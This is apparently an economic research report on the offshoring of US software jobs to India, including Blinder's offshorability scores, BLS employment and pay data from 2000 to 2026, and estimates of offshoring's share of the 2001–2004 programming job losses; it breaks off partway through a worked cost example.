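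Blinder and his research assistant, Yanliang Miao, then scored each occupation within its band by reading about its tasks. O*NET rates the importance of 41 standard activities in every job. "Assisting and caring for others", for instance, is rated 84 for a child-care worker and 4 for a data-entry keyer. Blinder and Miao gave lower scores to jobs that depended more on personal contact of this kind. Financial analysts got 76, and sales managers, who spend more of their time persuading people, got 26.

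Blinder gave programmers and data-entry keyers the top offshorability score of 100. Systems analysts got 93, and software engineers, as developers were then called, got 74. American statisticians also distinguish programmers from software engineers. Blinder judged that a programmer could work apart from colleagues, while an engineer had to be near the team, although the whole team could be abroad. He still classed both jobs as offshorable.

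The scores only rank jobs by how easily they could move abroad. A job scoring 100 is easier to move than one scoring 95, but not 5% easier, and neither score is a probability. To turn the ranking into a number of jobs, Blinder needed a cutoff, and he tried three. Counting only scores above 50 gave 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2% of the total. Counting scores of 37 and up gave 25.6%, and counting those of 26 and up gave 29.0%, or 37.8 million jobs. He thought the true share was between 26% and 29% over "a decade or two". Even the narrowest count included every programmer, systems analyst and software engineer in the country, about 1.66 million people.

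Blinder admitted that the scores were subjective and checked them in two ways. He first ranked the jobs with a formula that used O*NET's ratings for five activities that involve dealing with people. The formula's ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with his own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It placed telemarketers among the hardest jobs to move because they sell to people, even though they do it by telephone. Blinder took the disagreement as evidence against mechanical rankings, but acknowledged that a sceptic could count it against his own.

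For the other check, Blinder hired a human-resources professional to score the same occupations without seeing his results. Among the jobs both considered offshorable to some degree, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38. Blinder reports strong agreement on which jobs were impossible to move, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. But applying the formula he prints to the counts in his table gives only 0.44. The two judges agreed on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%. The second judge's scores therefore give some support to Blinder's broad division into movable and immovable jobs, but much less to his exact scores.

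Blinder and Krueger's *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009) gave the total more support. It drew on interviews with American households about the work people did. Some of its measures used the workers' own answers, and others used professional coders' classifications of the jobs. By every measure, roughly 25% of American jobs were offshorable, and the three measures that Blinder and Krueger preferred agreed with one another in 70% to 80% of cases.

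Blinder and Krueger also found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. This counts against the idea, common in 2004 magazine stories, that an employer could send a job abroad once somebody had written it as instructions.

### "Could" and "will"

Blinder consistently said he was measuring how many jobs companies could move abroad. He expected them to move only a fraction of those jobs, just as the United States still had steel and textile workers after decades of foreign competition. He distinguished his estimate from Forrester's, in which McCarthy forecast how many jobs would actually move. Blinder considered McCarthy's figure of 3.4 million "a very small number" in a workforce of over 140 million. His own total was about ten times larger because it counted jobs that could move, whether or not they would.

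Many people who quoted Blinder dropped this distinction, and his own wording sometimes encouraged them. He predicted elsewhere that tens of millions more Americans would begin to feel the job insecurity that factory workers already felt, though that prediction did not cover how many jobs would be lost.

Levine quotes a January 2006 BusinessWeek article estimating that companies had used perhaps a tenth of the potential market for offshoring technology and office work. The article's explanation was that executives still had a lot to learn about managing people abroad. If so, the rest of the work might follow once they had learned, so the low figure did not by itself show that Blinder's estimate was too high.

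### Ozimek's test

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), the economist Adam Ozimek checked whether the jobs Blinder had scored as easy to move offshore had disappeared. He compared Blinder's scores for 414 occupations with their employment growth over roughly the decade after 2007, using the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. He found no relation between an occupation's score and its growth.

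Ozimek repeated the calculation in several ways. He weighted occupations by size, then equally. Blinder had not given exact scores to most jobs he considered immovable, so Ozimek gave them all a score of 25, then tried leaving them out. He also dropped some occupations whose scores he had to average because the two sources classified jobs differently. None of the versions produced a statistically significant relation.

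Blinder's scores did predict which occupations would shift most toward working at home. The share of employed Americans who worked mainly at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and from 2007 to 2017 it rose most in the occupations with the highest scores. People could do these jobs at a distance, but many of those who did were still in the United States. Ozimek argued that researchers had assumed that a job would move abroad if it could be done outside the office.

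Ben Casselman of The New York Times gave a simpler tally of the results, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*. Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable, of which 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk. The number of actuaries had risen, for example, while data-entry work had declined. Together, the 26 occupations had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. The occupations in Blinder's next category had gained more than 1.5 million.

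An earlier check, covering 2001 to 2007, was slightly less encouraging. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 160 service occupations that companies might move abroad, and Levine reports that these grew a little faster than service jobs in general. But the 33 most exposed occupations, which included programmers, computer operators and support specialists, had below-average growth in both jobs and wages. Together with the small net loss in Ozimek's top group, this suggests that any harm was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where a comparison across hundreds of occupations can easily miss it.

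Another limit of Ozimek's test is that he was chief economist of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that published the study and earns money when companies hire people remotely. Much of the study is an argument for remote work. But its comparison of scores and job growth is based on Blinder's published ranking and government data, which anybody can check.

A more serious problem is that Ozimek's figures don't show how much these occupations would have grown without offshoring. An occupation that grew by 10% might have grown by 30% if companies had sent none of its work abroad. Demand for offshorable occupations may have been unusually strong, as it was for software, which would have hidden the jobs lost to offshoring. His data also start in 2007, after the slump in which American programmers had blamed India for their layoffs. They include the recession of 2007 to 2009, which cut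 employment in many occupations for reasons unrelated to offshoring.

Blinder had already answered this kind of test in his 2007 paper. He estimated how many jobs could move abroad but did not forecast how many would, so the estimate was not contradicted when the jobs stayed. He had also allowed a decade or two, and Ozimek looked at the first decade. This defends his estimate that 22% to 29% of jobs could move, but it is a weaker defence of another remark in the paper. Blinder had noticed that his scores were unrelated to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projections, and warned that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau expected. Ozimek found no general slowdown of that kind.

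The defence also does not settle whether foreign competition was hurting people who kept their jobs. Blinder's 2007 calculations suggested that it was, because workers in the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs earned about 14% less than other workers in his ranking with similar education. When he and Krueger examined the question again with their survey, they found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of a layoff.

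## Software employment in the United States and India since 2000

Software employment has grown since 2000 in both the United States and India. American employers had about 6.3 million full-time staff in computer and mathematical occupations in 2025, twice as many as in 2000. India's industry grew from a few hundred thousand workers around 2000 to roughly six million now. Both comparisons are approximate, because American statisticians changed their list of occupations in 2020 and Indian totals include call centres and bookkeeping as well as software.

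### American employment from 2000 to 2025

The longest American record comes from the Current Population Survey, in which interviewers ask a national sample of households about each member's work. The counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* data, using the 2026 editions for programmers and for all computer and mathematical occupations, and the 2020 edition for developers. They are in thousands and exclude part-time and self-employed workers.

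| Year | Programmers | Developers | Programmers and developers | All computer and mathematical occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689 | 707 | 1,396 | 3,051 |
| 2002 | 568 | 674 | 1,242 | 2,778 |
| 2003 | 492 | 701 | 1,193 | 2,790 |
| 2006 | 540 | 799 | 1,339 | 2,935 |
| 2007 | 485 | 872 | 1,357 | 3,117 |
| 2008 | 470 | 955 | 1,425 | 3,344 |
| 2009 | 431 | 902 | 1,333 | 3,151 |
| 2010 | 429 | 973 | 1,402 | 3,202 |
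| 2015 | 450 | 1,287 | 1,737 | 4,009 |
| 2019 | 425 | 1,714 | 2,139 | 4,947 |
| 2025 | 352 | – | – | 6,297 |

Programmers fared much worse than developers in the slump, which the dot-com bust and offshoring may both have deepened. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of full-time employees in the two occupations fell by 203,000, or about one in seven, and programmers accounted for 197,000 of that loss. The number of developers dipped in 2002 but had almost recovered by 2003. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole fell by 9% between 2000 and 2002 and then barely grew for two years.

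Employment recovered slowly, with the broad group passing its 2000 level in 2007 and programmers and developers together passing theirs in 2008. When Newsweek reported in March 2006 that everybody was now winning, these two occupations still had about 57,000 fewer full-time employees than in 2000. The recession pushed them below the 2000 level again in 2009, but they were back above it in 2010 and grew by more than half by 2019.

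Some of this growth would have happened anyway as the workforce expanded. The United States had 101.2 million full-time employees in 2000, according to the official table *Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*, and 121.5 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The number of full-time employees grew by 20% overall and by 106% in computer and mathematical occupations, whose share of the total rose from 3.0% to 5.2%.

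The number of programmers fell unevenly. More than half of the loss since 2000 came in the first three years, and employers then added 48,000 programmers by 2006. The count dropped again around the recession, reaching 411,000 in 2011, and stayed between 403,000 and 450,000 until 2019. It fell to 325,000 in 2024 and rose to 352,000 in 2025. Some of these yearly swings are probably due to chance, because the figures come from a household survey that reaches few programmers. But the average for 2023 to 2025 is 351,000, almost the same as the 2025 figure, so the occupation is about half the size it was in 2000.

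### Job titles and the 2020 change of categories

Some of the fall in programmer employment may reflect new job titles rather than lost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks.

Adding the two occupations together removes most of this problem, because moving workers from one title to the other doesn't change the total. The total fell by 203,000 between 2000 and 2003, so new titles cannot explain the programmers' losses in the slump. The programmers did not move to other computing jobs either, since employment in the broad computing group had fallen by 261,000 by 2003.

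The number of programmers in the United States fell by only 67,000 between 2003 and 2019, while the number of developers grew by more than a million. Retitling programmers as developers could explain the entire fall in programmers, but less than 7% of the growth in developers. The growth in American software employment is therefore much better established than the size of the decline in programmers.

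According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, 22% of programmers in 2024 were between 25 and 34 years old, compared with 36% of developers. This suggests that employers hire fewer newcomers as programmers. Employers may now give the developer title to recruits they would once have called programmers, or they may have stopped recruiting for the older kind of job.

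In January 2020 the bureau adopted a new list of occupations for the household survey and ended the old series on developers, so the table has no figure for them in 2025. The new list separates software developers, testers, web developers and web designers. The bureau did not revise the earlier years and warns that figures from 2020 onward are not strictly comparable with them.

The survey's 2024 table has 2,077,000 developers, 334,000 programmers, 82,000 testers and 54,000 web developers. These figures include part-timers and the self-employed, so they would be higher than the old ones even if employment had not changed. But for the number of full-time developers to have fallen below the 2019 figure of 1,714,000, more than 17% of the developers in 2024 would have to have been part-timers or self-employed. In the broad group the proportion was about 6.5%. The number of developers therefore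 almost certainly grew, unless the new definition brought in many people from neighbouring occupations.

The doubling of computer and mathematical employment is not quite a doubling of software employment, because the group also includes other work. Mathematical occupations, which include statisticians and operations analysts, rose from 291,000 full-time employees in 2019 to 656,000 workers of all kinds in 2024, and account for roughly a quarter of the group's growth since 2019. The catch-all category "computer occupations, all other" rose from 721,000 to 1,188,000 on the same two measures, so a growing number of people in computing fit none of the named occupations.

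### What employers report

The bureau also estimates the number of jobs in each occupation for its ten-year projections. It relies mainly on employers' reports, which differ from what households report. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* lists the estimate for developers, and the bureau's page on programmers lists the estimate for that occupation.

| 2024 | Household survey | Estimate from employers' reports |
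|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 334,000 | 121,200 |
| Developers | 2,077,000 | 1,693,800 |
| Both | 2,411,000 | 1,815,000 |
| Programmers' share of both | 14% | 7% |

Households report nearly three times as many programmers as employers do. The most likely reason is that many people describe their work to interviewers as programming while their employers classify them as developers. Self-employment does not explain the gap, because the lower figure also includes self-employed programmers, who hold about 6% of the jobs. Any current count of American programmers therefore depends on the source, and comparing an earlier household figure with a later employer figure would greatly exaggerate the decline.

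In both sources, developers now greatly outnumber programmers. In the household survey, the two groups were almost equal in size in 2000, but by 2019 programmers made up a fifth of the combined total.

A separate survey of employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), covers employees but not the self-employed. Its estimate for May 2025 was 1,687,890 software developers, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes official pay data. Each estimate combines three years of employers' answers, here from November 2022 to May 2025, so a sudden change in hiring would take time to appear.

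The newest household figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, show that 6,979,000 people worked in computer and mathematical occupations in the third quarter of 2026. That was 204,000 more than a year earlier, while total American employment fell by about 700,000. These comparisons are slightly uncertain because the bureau updates its population estimates every January.

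The bureau projected that the number of developer jobs would grow by 267,600 from 2024 to 2034, or about 26,800 a year. Its next projections, published in August 2026, lowered that growth to 17,470 a year, according to Wagedex (2026). In the earlier set, it had already projected a loss of 7,200 programmer jobs by 2034, partly because it expects companies to automate repetitive programming with AI.

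### American pay

People still employed as programmers have kept most of their pay advantage. In 2019 the median full-time programmer earned $1,586 a week, compared with $1,894 for developers and $917 for all full-time employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation*. By 2025, according to the bureau, the median had risen 29% to $2,043 for programmers and 31% to $1,204 for all full-time employees, so programmers' lead narrowed from 73% to 70%.

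The yearly figures are erratic. The programmers' median fell from $1,889 in 2023 to $1,836 in 2024 and then rose 11%, more likely because of who was in the sample than because of a sudden shortage of programmers.

Employers report a similar level of pay. In May 2024 the median programmer earned $98,670 a year, about twice the $49,500 of the median American worker. The combined median for developers and testers was $131,450. The median for programmers was $112,110 at software publishers and $92,850 at firms that design computer systems for other companies. These firms compete most directly with Indian suppliers, which may explain the lower pay, but their clients and type of work may also contribute.

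Median pay covers only people who still hold the job. If American companies sent their worst-paid programming work to India, the median for the remaining programmers would rise even if nobody got a raise. A comparison that begins in 2019 also cannot show whether offshoring held pay down in the 2000s, the period for which Blinder and Krueger found no systematic effect.

### India's exports

India's software exports grew from less than $0.2 billion in 1988 to $3.6 billion in 1998, according to *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article cites a World Bank estimate that Indian firms earned about $2.5 billion between 1996 and 1999 from Year 2000 software repairs alone.

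In the year to March 2026, India exported $221.4 billion of what its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, calls software services, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The figures for the previous two years come from the bank's own release on its annual survey of exporters. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

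| Year to March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 |
| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Back-office services | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Engineering services | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 |
| Sold to the United States | 103.2 | 108.3 | 119.7 |

The name is misleading, since more than a quarter of the total is for back-office services such as accounting and personnel administration. IT services and software products came to $153.4 billion, which is fairer to compare with the $3.6 billion of 1998. That is still a more than fortyfold increase, or about 15% a year for 27 years. Software products that Indian companies develop themselves remain a small part of the trade.

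American customers bought 54.1% of the total, and British customers 15.4%. More of the work is also now done in India. Offshore work had only just overtaken work at clients' premises in 2001–02, but by 2025/26 off-site work made up 91.7% of exports. Indian firms charge more for staff abroad, so offshore work probably accounts for an even larger share of hours worked.

Estimates of India's exports differ mainly because of what they include. Adding the local sales of Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries brings the Reserve Bank's total to $239.3 billion. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) reports $264.4 billion from the industry association NASSCOM, which counts technology exports more broadly. The Reserve Bank's number is better documented. Only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies it contacted replied, but they accounted for about 89% of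 the estimated exports, so the bank had to estimate little of the total.

### India's workforce

India's technology workforce around 2000 can only be estimated from a rough ratio. If the American information-technology workforce was eight to ten times the size of India's in the late 1990s, and the United States had about three million people in computer and mathematical jobs, India had roughly 300,000 to 400,000. Huxiu now puts India's technology workforce at six million. That figure is rounded, and such Indian totals usually include back-office staff, but even with a large error the workforce would be many times bigger than it was around 2000.

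Captive centres account for much of the recent growth. Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026) reports 2,117 such centres with about 2.36 million staff and revenue of $98.4 billion. About 506 of the companies on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest had one. Five years earlier there were about 1,600 centres with 1.7 million staff, according to International Business Times.

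These figures come from Nasscom and Zinnov's *Nasscom-Zinnov GCC Landscape Report 2026* (2026), which labels the staff number an estimate. Zinnov advises companies on such centres, and the head of a property developer signed the report's introduction alongside the two organisations' leaders. All of them benefit when the sector looks large. The figures are still plausible because they are consistent with the Reserve Bank's survey. Exports by private limited companies, the usual legal form of a captive centre, grew by 11.6% in 2024/25, while those of public limited companies, which include Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, grew by 1.3%.

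India's leading IT companies together added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of 2025/26, according to data that the Dutch bank ING cited and Huxiu repeated. Tata Consultancy Services announced about 12,200 job cuts as AI reduced the labour its contracts required. In the same year, India's exports of IT services rose by 12%. Export revenue and employment had risen together for most of the industry's history, but revenue is now a poor guide to the number of Indian jobs.

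### The two workforces compared

In 2003 Andy Grove of Intel warned that India could overtake the United States in software and technology-service jobs by 2010. By the figures above, India was still slightly behind in 2026, with about six million workers compared with almost seven million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations. Excluding mathematical workers from the American count would close the gap, but excluding back-office staff from the Indian count would widen it again. The American workforce doubled while India was catching up.

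Software work did go to India. American customers spend about $120 billion a year on Indian software and related services, and Indian staff do most of that work in India. But the American jobs did not all move there, and the United States has 3.2 million more full-time computer and mathematical employees than it had in 2000.

The Indian headcount also doesn't measure lost American jobs. The 2.36 million people in captive centres include staff of European and Asian companies, and many work in finance or engineering rather than software. American companies might never have created some of the other jobs if they had had to pay American wages.

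Many jobs could have left even though American employment grew. Forrester expected about 440,000 computer jobs to move abroad between the end of 2003 and 2015. American employers had 1.2 million more full-time staff in computer and mathematical occupations in 2015 than in 2003. If Forrester was right, they must have created about 1.66 million jobs to achieve that gain, or nearly four for every job that left.

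## How much of the 2001–2004 job loss was due to offshoring

Offshoring probably caused a large part of the fall in programmer jobs after 2000 and a smaller part of the fall in software jobs overall. Nobody can give an exact share because American companies were sending more work to India in the same years that the dot-com bust, the 2001 recession and the end of Year 2000 repairs reduced their need for software staff. A bank that laid off its programmers in 2002 might have moved their work to Bangalore, cancelled their projects or done some of each.

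Groshen, Hobijn and McConnell (2005), in *U.S. Jobs Gained and Lost through Trade*, pointed out that the supposed surge in offshoring coincided with a weak job recovery, which led many people to blame offshoring for the weak recovery. Since no agency counted offshored jobs, economists had to estimate the number from layoff reports, trade statistics and counts of jobs in India.

### Layoff reports

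The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of layoffs of 50 or more people came closest to a direct count. Brown and Siegel (2005), in *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work*, explain that a state official telephoned each employer. From January 2004, the official also asked whether the company had moved the work to another of its own sites or to a different company, where the work had gone and how many layoffs had resulted. Employers did not have to take part, but 95% did.

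In 2004, employers reported that 16,197 workers had lost their jobs because work moved abroad. That was 1.6% of workers in layoffs lasting more than 30 days, or 2.5% excluding seasonal layoffs. Mankiw and Swagel also give 1.6% for the six quarters to mid-2005. Only 3,292 of the workers lost their jobs to a different company abroad, so few of the jobs can have gone to Indian suppliers such as Infosys.

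In a fifth of the cases in which work moved, at home or abroad, the employer could not say how many layoffs resulted. But even if every job in these layoffs that employers did not trace to another American site had gone abroad, the total would be under 37,000, or less than 6% of non-seasonal layoffs.

The bigger problem is the layoffs that the survey did not cover. It included only workplaces with 50 or more staff, which had 56% of the jobs. Even a large workplace could let programmers go 20 at a time, or stop replacing those who left, and never be surveyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* concluded that the figures probably understated offshoring, especially of white-collar service jobs. Brown and Siegel also found that the person who answered the survey was often not senior enough to know about a decision to move work.

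Forrester's forecast implied that 225,000 service jobs would go abroad in 2004, about 14 times the number that employers reported for all industries. Either the forecast was far too high, the survey missed most of the moves, or both.

The new questions were also added too late to cover most of the software layoffs. In the long mass layoffs that the survey covers, software and computer-service companies laid off about 5,200 workers in 1999 and 36,000 in 2001. The number then fell every year, to 9,700 in 2004. For 2003, GAO reports that employers attributed 13,000 of 1.5 million layoffs, or 0.9%, to moving work overseas. But in that year officials recorded a move only if the employer volunteered it as the reason, and Brown and Siegel do not regard those answers as representative. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about offshoring in the years when most of the programming job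 losses occurred.

### Trade statistics

A company that replaces American programmers with Indian ones starts importing their work, so trade statistics should show the change. Mankiw and Swagel cite a study by the economist Borga, who used surveys by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis to calculate how much American multinationals bought from their foreign subsidiaries, including captive centres. Services from these subsidiaries fell from 0.4% of the parent companies' purchases in 1994 to 0.2% in 2002. If the figures are right, captive centres cannot have replaced many American workers by then.

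Borga's percentage excludes work that American companies bought from independent suppliers such as Infosys. The bureau tracked those purchases separately, and its figures for India were implausibly low. For 2003 it recorded $420 million in purchases of business, professional and technical services, the category that includes software, from independent suppliers in India. Indian figures put sales of similar services to the United States at $8.7 billion, about 20 times as much.

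In a second report on offshoring, in 2005, GAO explained much of this gap:

- India counted the earnings of Indian staff working temporarily in the United States, and the United States mostly did not. Indian officials thought this accounted for 40% to 50% of the difference.
- India counted software already installed on computers, which American statisticians treated as goods.
- India counted sales to American-owned companies in other countries as sales to the United States.
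- The American figure for India left out trade between parent companies and their subsidiaries, because the bureau did not trust the way companies divided it by country and type of service.
- The bureau was not surveying every importer. GAO gave it a list of companies that public sources had named as likely buyers of Indian services, and some were missing from its mailing lists.

Some of these differences make the Indian figure too high for measuring offshoring, and others make the American figure too low. The trend in the American figures is harder to explain. Imports of all private services from India fell slightly in those figures, from $1.90 billion in 2000 to $1.84 billion in 2002, while Infosys's revenue rose by about 80% over roughly the same period. *What Happened to the Great U.S. Job Machine* (Baily and Lawrence, 2004) describes the American figures as completely out of line with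 the visible growth of the Indian industry.

Mankiw and Swagel relied more on the American data. They noted that in 2004 the United States sold $75 billion of business, professional and technical services abroad and bought $40.7 billion. This is a good argument that trade in services benefited the country, but much weaker evidence about programmers, because foreign sales by American consultants do not restore the jobs of laid-off programmers.

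### Counting jobs in India

Baily and Lawrence estimated the jobs lost to offshoring by counting workers in India instead of using American data. According to NASSCOM, India's software workforce grew by 200,000 between the financial years 2000/01 and 2003/04, and 134,000 of the new workers served American customers. Baily and Lawrence assumed that each of them did the work of one American, which gave a loss of 134,000 American software jobs in three years. The same calculation for call centres and back offices gave 140,400. Together, the two losses averaged about 91,500 jobs a year.

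This method counts the jobs that the layoff survey missed. The Indian workforce grew whether a New York bank moved the work of ten programmers to India or hired there instead of at home.

The American service sector as a whole added about 2.1 million jobs a year in the 1990s but only 327,000 a year from 2000 to 2003. Offshoring to India could explain at most 5% of that slowdown. Baily and Lawrence blamed the general weakness in employment mainly on low demand within the United States.

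Baily and Lawrence considered 134,000 jobs too high even for software. Indian teams did more of the routine coding, so fewer Americans might have produced work of the same value. Low Indian prices also led customers to order software they would not have bought at American prices. William Nordhaus, an economist who discussed the paper at a Brookings conference, agreed that assuming each job in India replaced one American job gave only an upper limit. For a lower limit, he suggested calculating how many Americans the same money would have employed. Baily and Lawrence estimated that imported services cost about half as much as American ones, so his method would give roughly 67,000 jobs.

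The estimate also depended on where the Indian staff worked. NASSCOM said 40% of its members' technology work was done at customers' premises, and leaving out that share would reduce the estimate to 80,400 jobs. Baily and Lawrence kept it in because visa records showed no growth since 2000 in the number of Indians working in the United States on H-1B visas, so the new workers were probably in India. They also argued that a job done in New Jersey by an Indian firm's employee was still missing from American payrolls.

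Frank Levy, another discussant, said the estimate might instead be too low, because companies also sent work to other countries. An estimate by Bhagwati and two colleagues partly addresses this concern. They used job growth in India, Ireland and the Philippines to estimate a loss of about 65,000 American service jobs a year, fewer than Baily and Lawrence had attributed to India alone. Bednarzik (2005), in *Restructuring information technology*, lists this figure with four others. One comes from Forrester's forecast. Another, 500,000 a year from Bardhan and Kroll, is the whole fall in employment in industries they considered at risk, including losses to the recession. Charles Schultze estimated 52,000 to 72,000 jobs a year from import data, and the forecasting firm Global Insight estimated 34,000 a year in information technology. An American technology industry association sponsored the Global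 Insight study, and Schultze's figure has the weaknesses of the import data. Still, the estimates by Bhagwati, Schultze and Global Insight are fairly close, given their different methods.

### The choice of base year

The size of the slump depends on the starting year. Daniel Griswold of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in March 2004 that critics of outsourcing were comparing a recession with the "frenzied peak" of a boom. Employment in software and related services had grown by a million between 1993 and 2000, then fallen by 166,000 in two years. He wrote that employment across the technology industry was still no lower than in 1998.

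Baily and Lawrence made the same argument using occupational data from a government survey of employers. The table shows how much the number of jobs had changed by 2003.

| Occupation | Compared with 1999 | Compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | −18% | −19% |
| Software engineers | +36% | +6% |
| Computer support specialists | +4% | −8% |
| All information-technology occupations | +10% | −2% |

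The whole group had 65,490 fewer jobs than in 2000 but 230,390 more than in 1999, so whether it shows a loss depends on the base year. Companies had added nearly 300,000 jobs in a single year at the end of the boom, and would probably have cut many of them even if India had no software industry. The figures for support specialists fit this explanation well.

There were about 529,000 American programmers in 1999, 531,000 in 2000 and 432,000 in 2003. Their numbers had not surged in 2000, so the loss of nearly 100,000 jobs by 2003 was not a reversal of earlier over-hiring. Baily and Lawrence thought offshoring was the likely cause, because the work going to India was mainly routine coding.

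The evidence that offshoring caused the job loss is that a similar number of jobs appeared in India. India gained up to 134,000 software jobs, and the United States lost 99,090 programming jobs. Offshoring was therefore large enough to explain the whole loss, but this does not prove that it did. Retitling programmers as software engineers probably explains no more than 38,650 of the lost programming jobs, because the number of software engineers rose by only that many.

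### Comparing programmers with network administrators

Unemployment rates help separate the effects of the bust from those of offshoring. If offshoring had been the main cause of the slump, network administrators, whose jobs Blinder later classed as hard to move abroad, should have suffered much less than programmers. Bednarzik's figures, in percent, show that at first they did not.

| Occupation | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
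|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Software engineers | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Network administrators | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

By 2002, unemployment was about 6% among both programmers and network administrators. A general fall in demand for technology explains this better than offshoring does. In 2004, the rate fell by about two percentage points for software engineers and network administrators but by only 0.6 points for programmers. That smaller fall is what one would expect if companies were now sending programmers' work abroad.

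These rates come from the household survey, so small differences mean little. They also leave out people who gave up looking for work or took jobs in other fields. If many former programmers did either, the true difference between the occupations was larger.

### The critics' case

Technology workers' unions did not accept low official figures as proof that offshoring had little effect. Workday Magazine's *How many jobs are out sourced no one seems to know* reported that Marcus Courtney, president of the programmers' group WashTech, demanded better data and a policy response after GAO's 2004 report. Some critics also suspected that the government did not want to know the extent of offshoring. CRN's *Offshoring Data To Get Recrunched* reported that the White House had suppressed a 2004 Commerce Department study of offshoring. Congress then paid the National Academy of Public Administration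 for a new two-year study.

The critics were right that the official data missed most offshoring. According to a summary by Brookings (2004), economists at a June 2004 workshop could not tell from the available data which professions offshoring was affecting, or whether multinationals were moving work to low-wage countries.

Bednarzik's study gives the critics a stronger argument. American employers were eliminating jobs at a normal rate again soon after the recession, but employment stayed weak because they created unusually few new ones. The same was true in professional and business services, the sector that includes computer services. A survey of layoffs misses a company that expands in India and stops hiring at home. Bednarzik thought it reasonable to assume that offshoring had contributed modestly to the slow recovery.

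But most industries were not hiring, including many that could not send work abroad. Bednarzik's main explanation was that output per hour grew by 4.1% a year, the fastest in any recovery since the Second World War. Companies unsure whether demand would last got more work out of the staff they had.

Mankiw and Swagel also answered the critics with research on multinationals. One study of American manufacturers from 1982 to 1999 found that an extra $10 of pay at foreign subsidiaries went along with an extra $18 of pay in the United States. This does not prove that foreign hiring creates American jobs, because successful companies tend to grow everywhere. A study of manufacturers is also limited evidence about software. Mankiw and Swagel cite figures showing that, among American multinationals in computer and data-processing services, jobs abroad grew more than three times as fast as jobs at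 home between 1989 and 1999.

The best evidence against the critics is NASSCOM's count of Indian jobs, which doesn't depend on reports from American employers. NASSCOM also had no obvious reason to undercount jobs in its own industry. For the loss to India in these years to have been much larger, there would have to have been many more Indian workers than NASSCOM counted, or each would have to have replaced several Americans.

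### The share for programmers and for all software workers

The table compares the three versions of Baily and Lawrence's estimate with American job losses between 2000 and 2003. Employers reported 99,000 fewer programmers, while the household survey showed 197,000 fewer full-time programmers. The last column uses the household survey's fall of 261,000 in all computer and mathematical occupations.

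| Software jobs lost to India | Share of programmers' loss (employers) | Share of programmers' loss (households) | Share of loss in all computer and mathematical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134,000 (one for one) | More than all | 68% | 51% |
| 80,400 (without on-site staff) | 81% | 41% | 31% |
| 67,000 (Indian work at half the cost) | 68% | 34% | 26% |

Estimates of offshoring's share of the programming jobs lost range from a third to all of them. The upper end is unlikely, because it assumes that every new Indian software worker replaced a programmer, when some replaced testers or analysts. The number of full-time American programmers also rose by 48,000 between 2003 and 2006, while Indian exports kept growing, so part of the earlier loss must have come from the bust. Around half is a reasonable estimate, though the data are also consistent with a much higher or lower share.

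Across all software occupations, offshoring to India explains perhaps a quarter to a third of the net fall in American jobs, and at most about half. Its share is smaller if the loss also includes the jobs that companies would have added in normal years.

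## The costs of splitting software work between continents

Much software work stayed in the United States, even though employers who looked only at pay would have moved nearly every job that could be done remotely. The Mumbai project manager in Wired's article earned $11,000, against $70,000 in America, so the work could have taken six times as long in India and still cost less ($66,000).

But American companies paid more than Indian salaries. They paid a supplier's hourly rate, and then spent more on dealing with a supplier thousands of miles away. Hank Zupnick, the head of information technology at GE Real Estate, told Overby (2003), in *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing*, that somebody earning $10,000 a year in Hyderabad could cost an American company four to eight times that amount. Applying the same multiples to the salary of Wired's manager gives $44,000 to $88,000, so on a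 bad project the saving would have disappeared.

### A worked example at 2004 prices

The cost of an offshore project is the supplier's hourly rate times the hours needed, plus what the customer spends on management, travel, handing over the work and correcting mistakes. The customer saves money only if this total is lower than the cost of doing the work at home.

From January to March 2004, Infosys charged an estimated average of about $69 an hour for work at clients' sites and $27 an hour for work in India, assuming 160 working hours a month. Infosys told investors that its revenue for the quarter was $302.67 million, and about 97% of its revenue that year came from services. According to Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2004), work at clients' sites brought in 55.1% of services revenue from 14,796 billed person-months, and work in India brought in 44.9% from 31,011. The true rates were probably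 slightly lower, because the revenue seems to include some business that the person-months leave out. Rediff (2004) put the average rate of Satyam, another Indian supplier, at about $22 an hour.

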